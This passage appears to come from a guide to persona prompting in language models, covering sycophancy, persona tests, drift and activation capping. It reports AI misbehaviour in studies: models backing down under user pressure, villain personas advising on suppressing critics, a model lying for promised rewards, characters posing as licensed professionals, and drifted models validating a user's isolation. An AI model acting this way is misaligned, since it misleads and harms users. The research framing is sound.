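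A persona can also make written answers worse. When Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it started adding 3 and 6 and got the problem wrong. But in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, every persona raised scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task. That suggests the extra text helped, rather than the expertise it described.

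In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and had another model grade the answers out of five. With the best method of choosing a role, expertise depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, and accuracy barely changed (4.05 to 4.01). Roles helped with requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, but hurt explanations, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. The answers with roles were also longer and had more jargon, which could have raised their depth scores even if they were no deeper.

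So an expert title seems to affect how an answer reads more than whether it is right. All of these studies used small models or models from 2024 or earlier, and the effects could be much larger or smaller on the leading models of late 2026.

### When tone changes the answer

A model's tone can change without affecting its correctness on neutral questions, but not when a user pushes back. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini three personas and compared them with the model's default behaviour. The "objective" persona, which is close to the blunt editor, had instructions to correct mistakes directly and hold its position under social pressure. The "soft" persona led with agreement and raised concerns gently. The "hard" persona had instructions never to say that the user was wrong.

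| Persona | General knowledge, no pressure | Truthfulness after repeated challenges | Kinder feedback after "I really like" the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 94.7% |
| Soft | 53.6% | 44.7% | 91.6% |
| Hard | 53.6% | 8.7% | 90.4% |

The first column of figures comes from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the second from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. The last column shows how often the model's feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the work. A model unaffected by that claim would score about 50%.

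The four versions of the model did about equally well on general knowledge, but the prompt changed whether the model stuck to an answer. The 8.7% figure partly reflects obedience, since the hard persona's instructions told the model to back down. The result in the default row is more worrying, because a developer who writes no persona still gets a model that often backs down.

Prompts that ask for warmth can cause similar problems even when they don't mention agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025) mostly studied fine-tuning, but they also put their warmth instructions into system prompts for Llama 70B and Qwen 32B. When users stated a false belief, errors rose by up to 12 percentage points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues dispute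 that warmth itself is the cause, and their results with a prompt that limited warmth to emotional content support this view, at least on GPT-4o-mini.

None of their eight prompts greatly reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user on 89% of questions where the user revealed an opinion. Naveed and Fain had more success with a newer model and a prompt written specifically to reduce sycophancy. On one set of such questions, the model agreed with the user 54.8% of the time when given the objective persona, compared with 71.7% by default. A neutral model would agree 50% of the time.

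### The editor's prompt, rewritten

A first attempt at the blunt editor might look like this:

> You are Max Stone, a world-famous editor with thirty years' experience. Your favourite colour is black. You are blunt, sceptical and brutally honest.

A better version is longer, but nearly every sentence affects a reply:

> You are an AI editor who reviews drafts for writers. You are blunt and sceptical, because the writer will lose readers over any fault you leave in. When a user shares a draft, name its worst fault first, quote the words that cause it and explain how to fix it. Question any claim the draft doesn't support. Praise only what the writer should keep. If the writer disagrees, reconsider when they offer a new fact or a better reason, and otherwise keep your view. Say so when you are unsure. Be blunt about the text, never about the person. Use this manner only for feedback. If the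 user wants you to write something or needs comfort, use a tone that suits that. For example, if a draft opens "Since the dawn of time, people have told stories", you might reply, "Cut this sentence. You have no evidence for it. Open with the first story you discuss."

The revised prompt omits the name, the colour and the career. The colour has no use, and irrelevant details can lower accuracy. Mentioning a thirty-year career could lead the model to invent anecdotes, and calling the editor famous is unlikely to improve its advice. If a product needs a named character, the developer should compare results with and without the name. Calling the editor an AI lets the model answer truthfully when a user asks what it is.

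The revised prompt also drops "brutally honest", because people who describe themselves that way in ordinary text are often cruel. Instead, it describes what a blunt response looks like and explains how bluntness serves the writer. That explanation should help the model in cases the rules don't cover, such as a draft with no serious faults.

The sentence about disagreement adapts one from Naveed and Fain's objective prompt: "If the user repeats an assertion more forcefully, that is not new evidence". Without it, the editor might be blunt in its first reply but back down in its second. They tested their prompt's dozen or so instructions only together, so nobody knows how much this one contributed.

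The third paragraph limits where the persona applies. Without that limit, a user who asks the editor for a condolence letter may get a blunt one. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Shaping your agent's personality*, includes a similar line in a sample prompt: "Do not automatically force this personality onto written artifacts". The example at the end shows how short and direct a reply can be. If the editor opens every review with "Cut it", the developer should add different kinds of examples.

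Users may not like a persona written to be objective. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the model. The objective persona scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard persona, even though its prompt included an instruction to be respectful. For trust, it scored 3.73, against 4.26 for the default. The results don't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it.

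In a second study, 198 other people used the model for feedback on their own emails. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for those with the default, but their final emails were not detectably better. A developer who revises the editor's prompt to raise user ratings could easily end up removing the bluntness.

### What products let people change

ChatGPT offers ready-made personas in a settings menu. Tom's Guide's *I changed ChatGPT's personality and it's 10x more useful now* lists eight base styles: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each of which can be set to more, less or default. Users can also write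 custom instructions that tell ChatGPT what to know about them and how to respond, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026).

These layers can conflict. A change of personality applies to every chat, including old ones, but OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override it. For example, a user who picks Cynical may see no change because they asked for politeness months earlier. Instructions during a conversation can also alter or hide the personality.

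OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that users keep "the same capabilities" while adjusting the tone. This is plausible for emoji but less certain for warmth, because warmth prompts reduced accuracy in other models. A user who turns warmth up should probably check whether ChatGPT still corrects their mistakes.

Character.ai let users write a character's description from the character's own point of view and add a greeting and sample conversations. One persona could therefore combine traits, first-person text and examples. Users could also rate the character's replies from one to four stars.

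Companies also set some limits where a prompt can't change them. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and lets developers give Claude another name and personality, but it trains Claude not to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The *Persistent Personas?* template tells the model never to reveal that it is an AI, which would conflict with that training. Character.ai put its limits outside the character's text, with a separate, filtered model for teenagers and notices telling users that the characters weren't real people. It later barred under-18s from chatting with characters. Those measures did not stop characters from making false claims about themselves. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company over characters that posed as licensed medical professionals, including one that said it could practise in the state.

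## Testing whether the model has taken on the character

A developer who has written the editor's prompt will probably check it by opening a new conversation and asking "Who are you?" If the model answers that it is an AI editor who reviews drafts, it has at least received the prompt. But the model only had to repeat the prompt to give that answer, so the reply is poor evidence of what it will do when a nervous writer shares a weak first page.

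Models take on new names easily. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* (2026) describes an experiment in which a one-line system prompt told each of seven models that it was a different model. In 29 of the 38 pairings, the model gave the new name at least 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed all ten times that it was Kimi, a Chinese model. The models also changed their stated knowledge cutoff to match the new name.

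*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) points out that personality psychologists have at least three kinds of evidence about a person: what people report about themselves, how observers describe them, and what they do. A model that gives its persona's name is providing only a very limited self-report, so testers also need to check whether its behaviour fits the persona.

### Four versions of one villain

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of whether a model has taken on a persona. The test runs 30 items on each combination of model, persona and method of inducing the persona. Each item is a prompt, or a short series of prompts, with a marking scheme. Another language model sorts the replies into categories, and the item's score is the share of replies in the target category. Eleven measures drawn from these items make up two summary scores, which run from 0 to 1.

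Persona-Adoption Depth measures how far the model identifies as the character. Its five measures are how often the model introduces itself as the character, how often it avoids calling itself an AI, how rarely it admits to playing a part, whether it stays in character under pressure, and whether the character or the assistant dominates when the model explains how the two are related. One pressure item is a request for the model to step out of any character and say who it is as a language model.

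Value Drift specifically covers behaviour that gets worse. Five of its six measures use harmful requests that a model should refuse and questions about power and morality. For the sixth, the model writes a short program in character, and the tester then asks the model whether its knowledge of the programming language has limits, as it should if the character is a villain from a world of magic.

Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, in four ways: 32 biographical examples in the prompt, a two-sentence system prompt, plain fine-tuning, and "gated" fine-tuning, which is meant to make the persona appear only when a pair of tags is present.

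| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Persona-Adoption Depth | Value Drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 in-context examples | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort or as Tom Riddle, his original name. When the tester asked for advice on suppressing critics, the version built from examples refused in the Assistant's ordinary words, while the other three gave advice. Asking only for a name would not have revealed this difference.

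The system prompt matched or beat plain fine-tuning on every identity measure for both Voldemort and Stalin, but plain fine-tuning produced more misaligned answers on a few behaviour measures. The fine-tuning in this comparison was narrow, so the result may not carry over to character training. A later section compares it with contrary findings.

The wording of the system prompt affected drift much more than depth. Four versions that told the model to stay in character scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on depth and between 0.56 and 0.66 on drift. A prompt that said only "You are Lord Voldemort" still scored 0.85 on depth, but only 0.18 on drift. The name was enough to make GPT-4.1 talk like Voldemort, but it acted like him mostly because of the instruction to answer in character. This is a reason for the editor's prompt to describe what the editor does with a draft, as the rewritten prompt in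 the previous section does, and not to rely on the word "editor".

### Deep without being harmful

A model can adopt a persona deeply without becoming dangerous. Berczi and colleagues also used Marie Curie as a harmless control, and models adopted her persona deeply with almost no value drift. Spiral, a mystical persona that some users had drawn out of GPT-4o, gave a similar result. It reached a depth of 0.81 and refused all 40 harmful requests in its own strange voice.

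Thor is a persona that models adopted on their own in an earlier study of training gone wrong, and it describes itself as an AI that exposes threats. Berczi and colleagues reproduced it with a system prompt that waived ethical constraints. The model called itself Thor in all eight replies, but it went back to sounding like the Assistant on stricter questions, which gave it a depth of 0.51. It also refused all 40 harmful requests.

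The drift score measures movement towards harm, so a Curie persona that explained radioactivity badly, or agreed with everything the user said, could still score close to zero. A low score shows that a persona is safe in the respects tested, but not that it has changed the model's behaviour in any useful way. A developer who wants a blunt editor would learn almost nothing from the score about whether the model is blunt.

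No combination in the study had high drift with low depth, probably because every persona tested had a name or an identity to adopt. The result is therefore weak evidence that behaviour changes only after the model takes on an identity. The warmth prompts in the previous section gave the model no new identity and still raised its error rate.

### Why Claude scored low

Models differed widely in how readily they took on the character of Voldemort. With the same system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 on depth and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. Claude mostly answered the identity questions as itself and seldom refused them outright. It scored 0.43 on introducing itself as Voldemort, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Its system-prompted personas were shallow for all four characters, including Curie, so an aversion to villains can't fully explain the result. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's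 character training and safety training are responsible, but they had no way to separate the effects of the two.

The depth score also penalizes honesty, since a model loses marks for saying that it is an AI or admitting that it is playing a part. Some of Claude's low score may therefore reflect its training not to deny being an AI, rather than a failure to take on the character. An editor whose prompt openly calls it an AI would also lose marks for saying so. For a persona like that, a better measure of depth is whether it keeps the editor's standards and manner when asked what it is.

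### How far to trust the scores

Most of the scores are based on eight replies per item. Even if all eight pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate extends down to 63%. For the four Voldemorts, Berczi and colleagues increased the number of replies per item to 32, and the scores changed little. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning runs, so nobody knows how much a second run would differ from the first.

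The judge was GPT-4.1, the same model playing Voldemort. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the four versions again as a check. None of the depth scores moved by more than 0.01, and the system prompt's drift fell from 0.64 to 0.58. This is reassuring, though the check covers only one persona on one model.

The wording of the questions affected the scores far more than the choice of judge did. A leading question suggests the answer the tester hopes for, and chat models readily follow such hints. On one probe, which told the gated Voldemort to step out of character, the score was 0.80 with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one. On another, the rate at which gated versions acknowledged playing a part fell from 0.95 to 0.45 with open wording. Several of the team's early findings disappeared when the questions were open, and the published scores use the open wordings.

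Tests of behaviour also need a control, because a system prompt can change a model's behaviour without giving it the intended character. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* found that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 lied less when told it was Claude, but that the name Claude had no detectable effect beyond that of any assistant role. In short scenarios that promised it a reward for lying, GLM lied in 63% to 69% with no system prompt and in 22% when told it was Claude. A system prompt containing only the date cut the rate to 43%, and other assistant identities, including GLM's own name, cut it to between 20% and 40%.

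GLM's style did change with the name, but not quite toward Claude's real style. As Claude, it wrote "I appreciate" in 61% of its replies, compared with 1% for the real Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model seems to have been imitating a popular idea of how Claude talks. The same can happen with any well-known character, and a judge that relies on the same popular idea may well mark the caricature as a success.

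### The case for personality questionnaires

Psychologists have spent decades refining personality questionnaires, and a model can fill one in within seconds. Most of this research uses the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The respondent rates statements such as "I am the life of the party" on a five-point scale.

The most careful argument for using these tests on models comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, under 1,250 variations of the prompt. They then checked, as a psychologist would for any new test, whether items about the same trait got consistent answers, whether scores from the two questionnaires agreed, and whether the scores went with related measures, such as low agreeableness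 with aggression.

Scores on the two questionnaires were essentially uncorrelated in the base versions of Llama 2, but they agreed closely in large post-trained models, with an average correlation of 0.90 in GPT-4o. Serapio-García and colleagues also wrote prompts that set a trait at one of nine levels, using 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". In eleven of the twelve models they tested with these prompts, the questionnaire scores closely followed the requested level, and traits the prompt didn't mention mostly stayed the same. A developer could use a questionnaire this way to check whether a prompt for bluntness has also made the character anxious.

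Agreement between questionnaires only shows that self-reports are consistent with each other, so the researchers also had four models write social media posts under the same prompts. They then used existing software to estimate personality from the posts. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

That comparison is biased in the models' favor because the models received the same instruction, such as to be extremely talkative, before both the questionnaire and the posts. The correlation therefore partly shows that a model can follow one instruction twice, whereas nobody had told the people in the earlier research what to be like. Writing a cheerful post is also closer to describing a cheerful person than to behaving like one when something goes wrong.

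In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García makes a fair case for keeping the tests. He argues that rules about AI personality are pointless unless people know what they are measuring, and that his team's method can check whether a given test predicts behaviour.

### When the answers and the behaviour come apart

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) ran that kind of check on twelve post-trained models. Each model completed a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one task, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched sides. The remaining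 tasks measured social bias and two aspects of how honest the model was about its own confidence. Each model completed all the questionnaires and tasks 27 times with different settings.

Traits correlate with behaviour in known directions in people. Only about 24% of the correlations between a trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant in the models, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, but only Qwen 235B was clearly above chance, at 82%.

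Han and colleagues then gave the models a persona prompt for agreeableness and tested whether questionnaire answers and sycophancy could be used to predict that the prompt was present. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was present by about 50, but the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. Three styles of persona prompt gave broadly similar results, and a prompt for self-regulation likewise had no clear effect on risk-taking in the card game.

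Persona prompts can still change behaviour, as the studies of sycophancy in the previous section found. One of them, by Shah and colleagues, compared characters of every temperament, which makes a relationship between temperament and sycophancy easier to detect than comparing one agreeable persona with a default. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) also reports effects of Big Five traits on capability and safety. But Han and colleagues' results show that a questionnaire can't prove that behaviour has changed.

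The questionnaire was part of the problem, because broad traits predict specific acts poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Several of the same researchers therefore tried narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about the exact behaviour being tested, such as whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully in this game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers and behaviour correlated at 0.40, about as well as intentions predict behaviour in people. That average excludes the social bias task, where models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Big Five scores predicted behaviour no better than chance. Of 88 correlations, three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

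Then the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, because the models had been acting on answers they could still see in the conversation. For honesty, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Thirty persona prompts made the self-reports more consistent between conversations in most cases, but they didn't restore the correlation in any model that had lost it.

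If a developer asks the editor whether it will resist flattery and then flatters it in the same conversation, the question itself may affect how it responds. Flattering it in a new conversation avoids this problem.

Questionnaires have other faults. According to *ActTraitBench* (2026), models often agree with statements that contradict each other, and flagship models often give different answers when retested. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models gave more socially desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) checked models' test answers against six defining characteristics of personality and concluded that the answers fully met none. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found self-reports too weak to predict what a model would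 do. A questionnaire is still an easy way to compare two drafts of a prompt. Revealed-preference scores, covered in the section on character training, avoid some of these faults by inferring traits from a model's choices.

### What Anthropic tests before release

AI companies also measure character, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour that included character traits. Anthropic reports that the model scored particularly high on adherence to Claude's constitution, the document that describes the values Claude should have.

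According to *Constitutional Adherence*, Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview scores the model's adherence on 15 dimensions, including honesty and "psychological security" (staying grounded when someone challenges its identity or values). Mythos Preview beat the earlier Claude models on eight dimensions and was statistically level with the next best on the other seven.

These are tests of the default persona. The test of psychological security resembles Personascope's pressure items, with the Assistant as the character, and a model that does well on it should be harder to turn into a different character. A developer choosing a model to play the editor can't use such a score to predict how well the model will play that role.

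### An order for testing a persona

The following order starts with the cheapest test, so that a broken prompt fails early. The editor serves as the example.

1. Identity. Ask the model what it is and what it does, in a new conversation. A wrong answer usually means that the prompt isn't reaching the model or that something else in the context is overriding it. A right answer only means that the next test is worth running.

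2. A request to step out. Ask the model to drop any role and say what it is, and then give it a draft. The editor should say truthfully that it is an AI and go on to name the draft's worst fault. With a fictional character, the developer has to decide beforehand when the model should hold the role and when it should admit to being an AI, because otherwise there is no way to mark the reply.

3. Ordinary tasks. Give the editor a dozen drafts, most with one serious fault that the tester has chosen and a couple with none. Check whether it finds the fault, puts it first and quotes the words responsible. Include a request for a condolence letter, to see whether the bluntness stays out of it, and some factual questions, to see whether accuracy has dropped.

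4. Value-laden questions. Have a writer insist on a false claim, beg for praise or ask the editor to make up a source. Add some requests that the model refuses without the persona, and check that it still refuses them.

Tests 3 and 4 need control runs on the same inputs, one with no system prompt and one with a plain prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". If the plain prompt produces the same change, the character didn't cause it. Every item should first be tested in its own conversation, and some should be repeated late in a long one, since *Persistent Personas?* found that models revert towards their default as a dialogue goes on.

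The tester should then repeat the whole set with reworded but still open-ended questions, and with a reworded persona prompt, because a result may hold for only one phrasing. A language model can do most of the marking, but a person should read a sample of the replies, including some that passed. The number of runs depends on how much a failure would matter. Even thirty passes out of thirty don't rule out an editor that gives in to one writer in ten.

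## How character drifts in long conversations

A persona that passes every test in a new conversation can still fade in a long one. A model prompted to be a blunt editor may cut a writer's first sentence, then forty messages later call a weak ninth chapter "a strong draft". Researchers first explained this by suggesting that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows, even though it remains at the top of the text. Later work supports part of that explanation, but also shows that drift depends on the subject of the conversation as well as its length, and that a model can drift even without an assigned persona.

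### Eight rounds and a fading prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, gave two copies of a chat model different system prompts and let them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told to be joyful and the other to reply only in French. The researchers then went back to each round and replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored the answer. For the French prompt, it estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, some about characters and others about languages, formats or facts to remember, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations.

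Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less over the rounds. It also gradually began to follow its partner's instructions, which it had not been given. In the example above, the French speaker would have become more joyful.

Li and colleagues suspected that drift comes from the attention mechanism, the part of the network that lets a model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. Each of the model's many attention heads gives every token so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The total weight on the system prompt is π. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 100-token prompt would get half of it in a 200-token conversation and 5% in a 2,000-token one.

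In one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, by contrast, the researchers found that π stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between replies. They offer a geometric explanation based on a simplified network, in which the activations for the system prompt lie in a narrow cone and whatever the model writes stays inside it. The activations for a user's words can point in other directions. This widens the cone, so the prompt takes up a smaller part of it and has less influence.

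Attention to the prompt fell as drift increased, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other, and Li and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. They also tried split-softmax, which increases the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 0.09 becomes 0.3. The model then followed its prompt better, but its exam scores fell somewhat. This fits the hypothesis, but extra attention to an instruction would probably make the model follow it better whatever had caused the drift.

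To separate the prompt's effect from that of the conversation it leads to, a later experiment by Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, placed the same human-written text after two different prompts and measured how far apart the model's activations remained. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7. Each time the text doubled in length, about 62% to 68% of the difference remained. Xiang then raised the attention on the prompt just enough to offset the growing context. In the last layer of one small model, this slowed the decay, lowering α from 0.65 to 0.25, while an equally strong placebo boost lowered it only to 0.53.

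That is better evidence for dilution than the 2024 study had, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the prompts were ordinary sentences rather than instructions. Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor guide to how much of the prompt survives, because trained heads put a lot of weight on tokens that carry no information specific to the prompt. The pattern Li and colleagues saw in a single head may therefore be weak evidence about the model as a whole.

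A blunt editor character can persist even if the system prompt's instruction fades from the activations, because the editor's earlier replies are still in the conversation and can keep the next one blunt.

### An assigned persona slides back

A persona has to last longer than eight rounds to get through a tutoring session or a book edit. *Persistent Personas?* tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten different lengths and added test questions after each cut.

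The characters' style, background knowledge and consistency all got worse over time, and did so faster when the user wanted help with tasks. The models stayed coherent, but their personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the persona's answers from the default ones had fallen by 41%. Every conversation fitted within the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process, so the model still had the full persona description.

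Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest drifted. At the start, the personas answered more unsafe questions than the default model did, but they refused more of them as the character faded, so for some purposes the drift was an improvement. But a tutor told to teach by asking questions may start giving away the answers, and a user who never saw the system prompt wouldn't know anything had gone wrong.

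The interviews are a problem for the simplest version of the account in the section on how a system prompt works. In that version, in-character replies add evidence for a persona, so 100 rounds of them should have strengthened it. The persona weakened instead, though more slowly than in the task conversations. Perhaps each reply was already slightly out of character and made the next one more so, but nobody has tested that.

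Other researchers have also observed this drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites one study in which several kinds of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer, and another in which models stopped following a user's constraints and returned to their default style.

It's less clear how far the drift goes. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) compared several models' next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as an example of a model that keeps to the user's goal. Over about eight to ten turns, the difference stayed roughly level instead of growing, and reminders of the goal reduced it. Large differences also tended to shrink on the next turn, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. But random variation around a fixed level would produce the same pattern, and ten turns may be too few to reveal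 slow drift. Persona drift could still plausibly level off eventually, since a model that has fully returned to the Assistant can't go back any further.

### A map of characters

The Assistant is a persona too, and a model can drift away from it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) first mapped the characters that three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) can play. They used 275 roles, ranging from editor and consultant to ghost, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another model checked which replies were in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over those replies to get vectors for each role, with full and partial role-play averaged separately.

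They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differ most. The most important direction had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The roles had similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered the same questions in their default Assistant character, their activations were within 0.03 of the reviewers' end, on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the other main directions, they were nearer the middle.

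Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the full role-play vectors. A reply's projection on this axis measures how Assistant-like its activations are. Pushing activations along the axis also changes behaviour. Qwen normally gave its own name when asked while playing a debugger, but when pushed away from the Assistant, it called itself Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

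Much of this structure seems to come from pre-training. When the researchers ran replies from the post-trained Gemma 2 through its public base version, they found nearly the same main directions. Both versions processed the same text, which probably explains some of the match. A second test avoids that problem. The researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant end while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model.

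The axis is a useful measure but not a complete description of the Assistant. Danilov and colleagues built a similar direction and treated it only as a scale. In their experiments, features that switch a model between the Assistant and storytelling also moved it between the Assistant and role-play, so the axis may partly measure the difference between answering a question and telling a story. Some changes of character may also barely register on it. For example, the reviewer role is already close to the Assistant, so a model acting as a blunt editor might hardly move along the axis even if it lost all its bluntness. In Qwen, a different, less important direction ran roughly from empathetic to blunt.

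### What moves the Assistant

Lu and colleagues next had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the models under test, which had no system prompt. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or discussed the nature and self-awareness of AI. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

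Individual messages that asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the Assistant persona. Others moved it away by revealing emotional distress, asking for a particular literary voice or pressing the model to describe its inner experience.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Embeddings of 15,000 user messages predicted the next reply's position on the axis well, with an R² (the share of the variation they account for) of 0.53 to 0.77. But they hardly predicted how far the reply had moved from the previous one, with an R² of 0.10.

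The two results are consistent if a message largely determines where the model ends up, regardless of where it was before. Suppose a philosophical question tends to produce a reply at position 2. If the previous reply was at 8, the model moves by 6, and if it was at 3, the model moves by 1. Someone who sees only the question can predict the new position but not how far the model moves to reach it.

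That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Assistant character fades simply because a conversation is long. If length alone were responsible, a coding conversation and a therapy-like one would drift equally far by the fifteenth turn. But the study doesn't rule out that a system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows, because the models it tested had no system prompt. The latest message also partly reflects earlier turns, since people rarely open a conversation with what they say on turn twelve. If the user's messages changed gradually, the result would look like gradual drift in the model.

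For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions from people working with AI agents, mostly on software. In their main comparison, they gave 23 models the history of one session, cut off at various points, and then asked a question unrelated to the task. For example, a model that claims no favourite programming language in a new chat may say "Python" and explain why after hours of debugging. A judge model scored how Assistant-like the answers were from 0 to 3. In 17 of the 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

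This drift often appeared at the earliest point measured and then persisted, rather than building up steadily. Summarising the earlier conversation to save space, as coding agents do, didn't reliably remove it. Both versions of the test ended with the same question, so the earlier text must have made the difference.

The result doesn't directly contradict what Lu and colleagues found about coding. They measured activations while a model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question. A model could act like the Assistant while coding and still answer that question in a more personal way. The scoring also counts a stated preference, such as liking Python, as drift, though many users would be happy with an agent that has one. Some models also changed in less welcome ways, ignoring a required output format and writing much longer answers in ordinary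 chat after a long session.

### When drift does harm

Moving away from the Assistant makes harmful characters possible, but the harm also depends largely on which character the model adopts. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. When the first reply was close to the Assistant, the second was very rarely harmful. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon's replies were more harmful.

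Some of the simulated conversations went badly without any attempt to misuse the model. In one, the user asked Qwen whether it was conscious. Qwen hedged at first but gradually gave way as the user kept pushing. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen dismissed the concern and called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, a lonely user grew attached to Llama and began to withdraw from other people. Llama failed to recognise a mental health emergency and encouraged the withdrawal. In both cases, the projection on the Assistant Axis fell as the conversation got worse, so a developer with access to the activations could in principle treat a drop as a warning sign.

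### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to hold the model in place. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor under the projection and intervenes only when the activation falls below it:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the projection and τ is the floor. Suppose the projection is 3 and the floor is 5. Then h·v − τ is −2, which is less than 0, so the formula adds 2v to the activation. Because v has length 1, this raises the projection by 2, to 5. If the projection were 7, h·v − τ would be 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 would be 0, and the formula would change nothing. The formula never changes the parts of the activation at right angles to the axis, so the model keeps most of its information about what it is discussing. Ordinary activation steering, which a later section covers, adds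 its vector whether or not the model has drifted.

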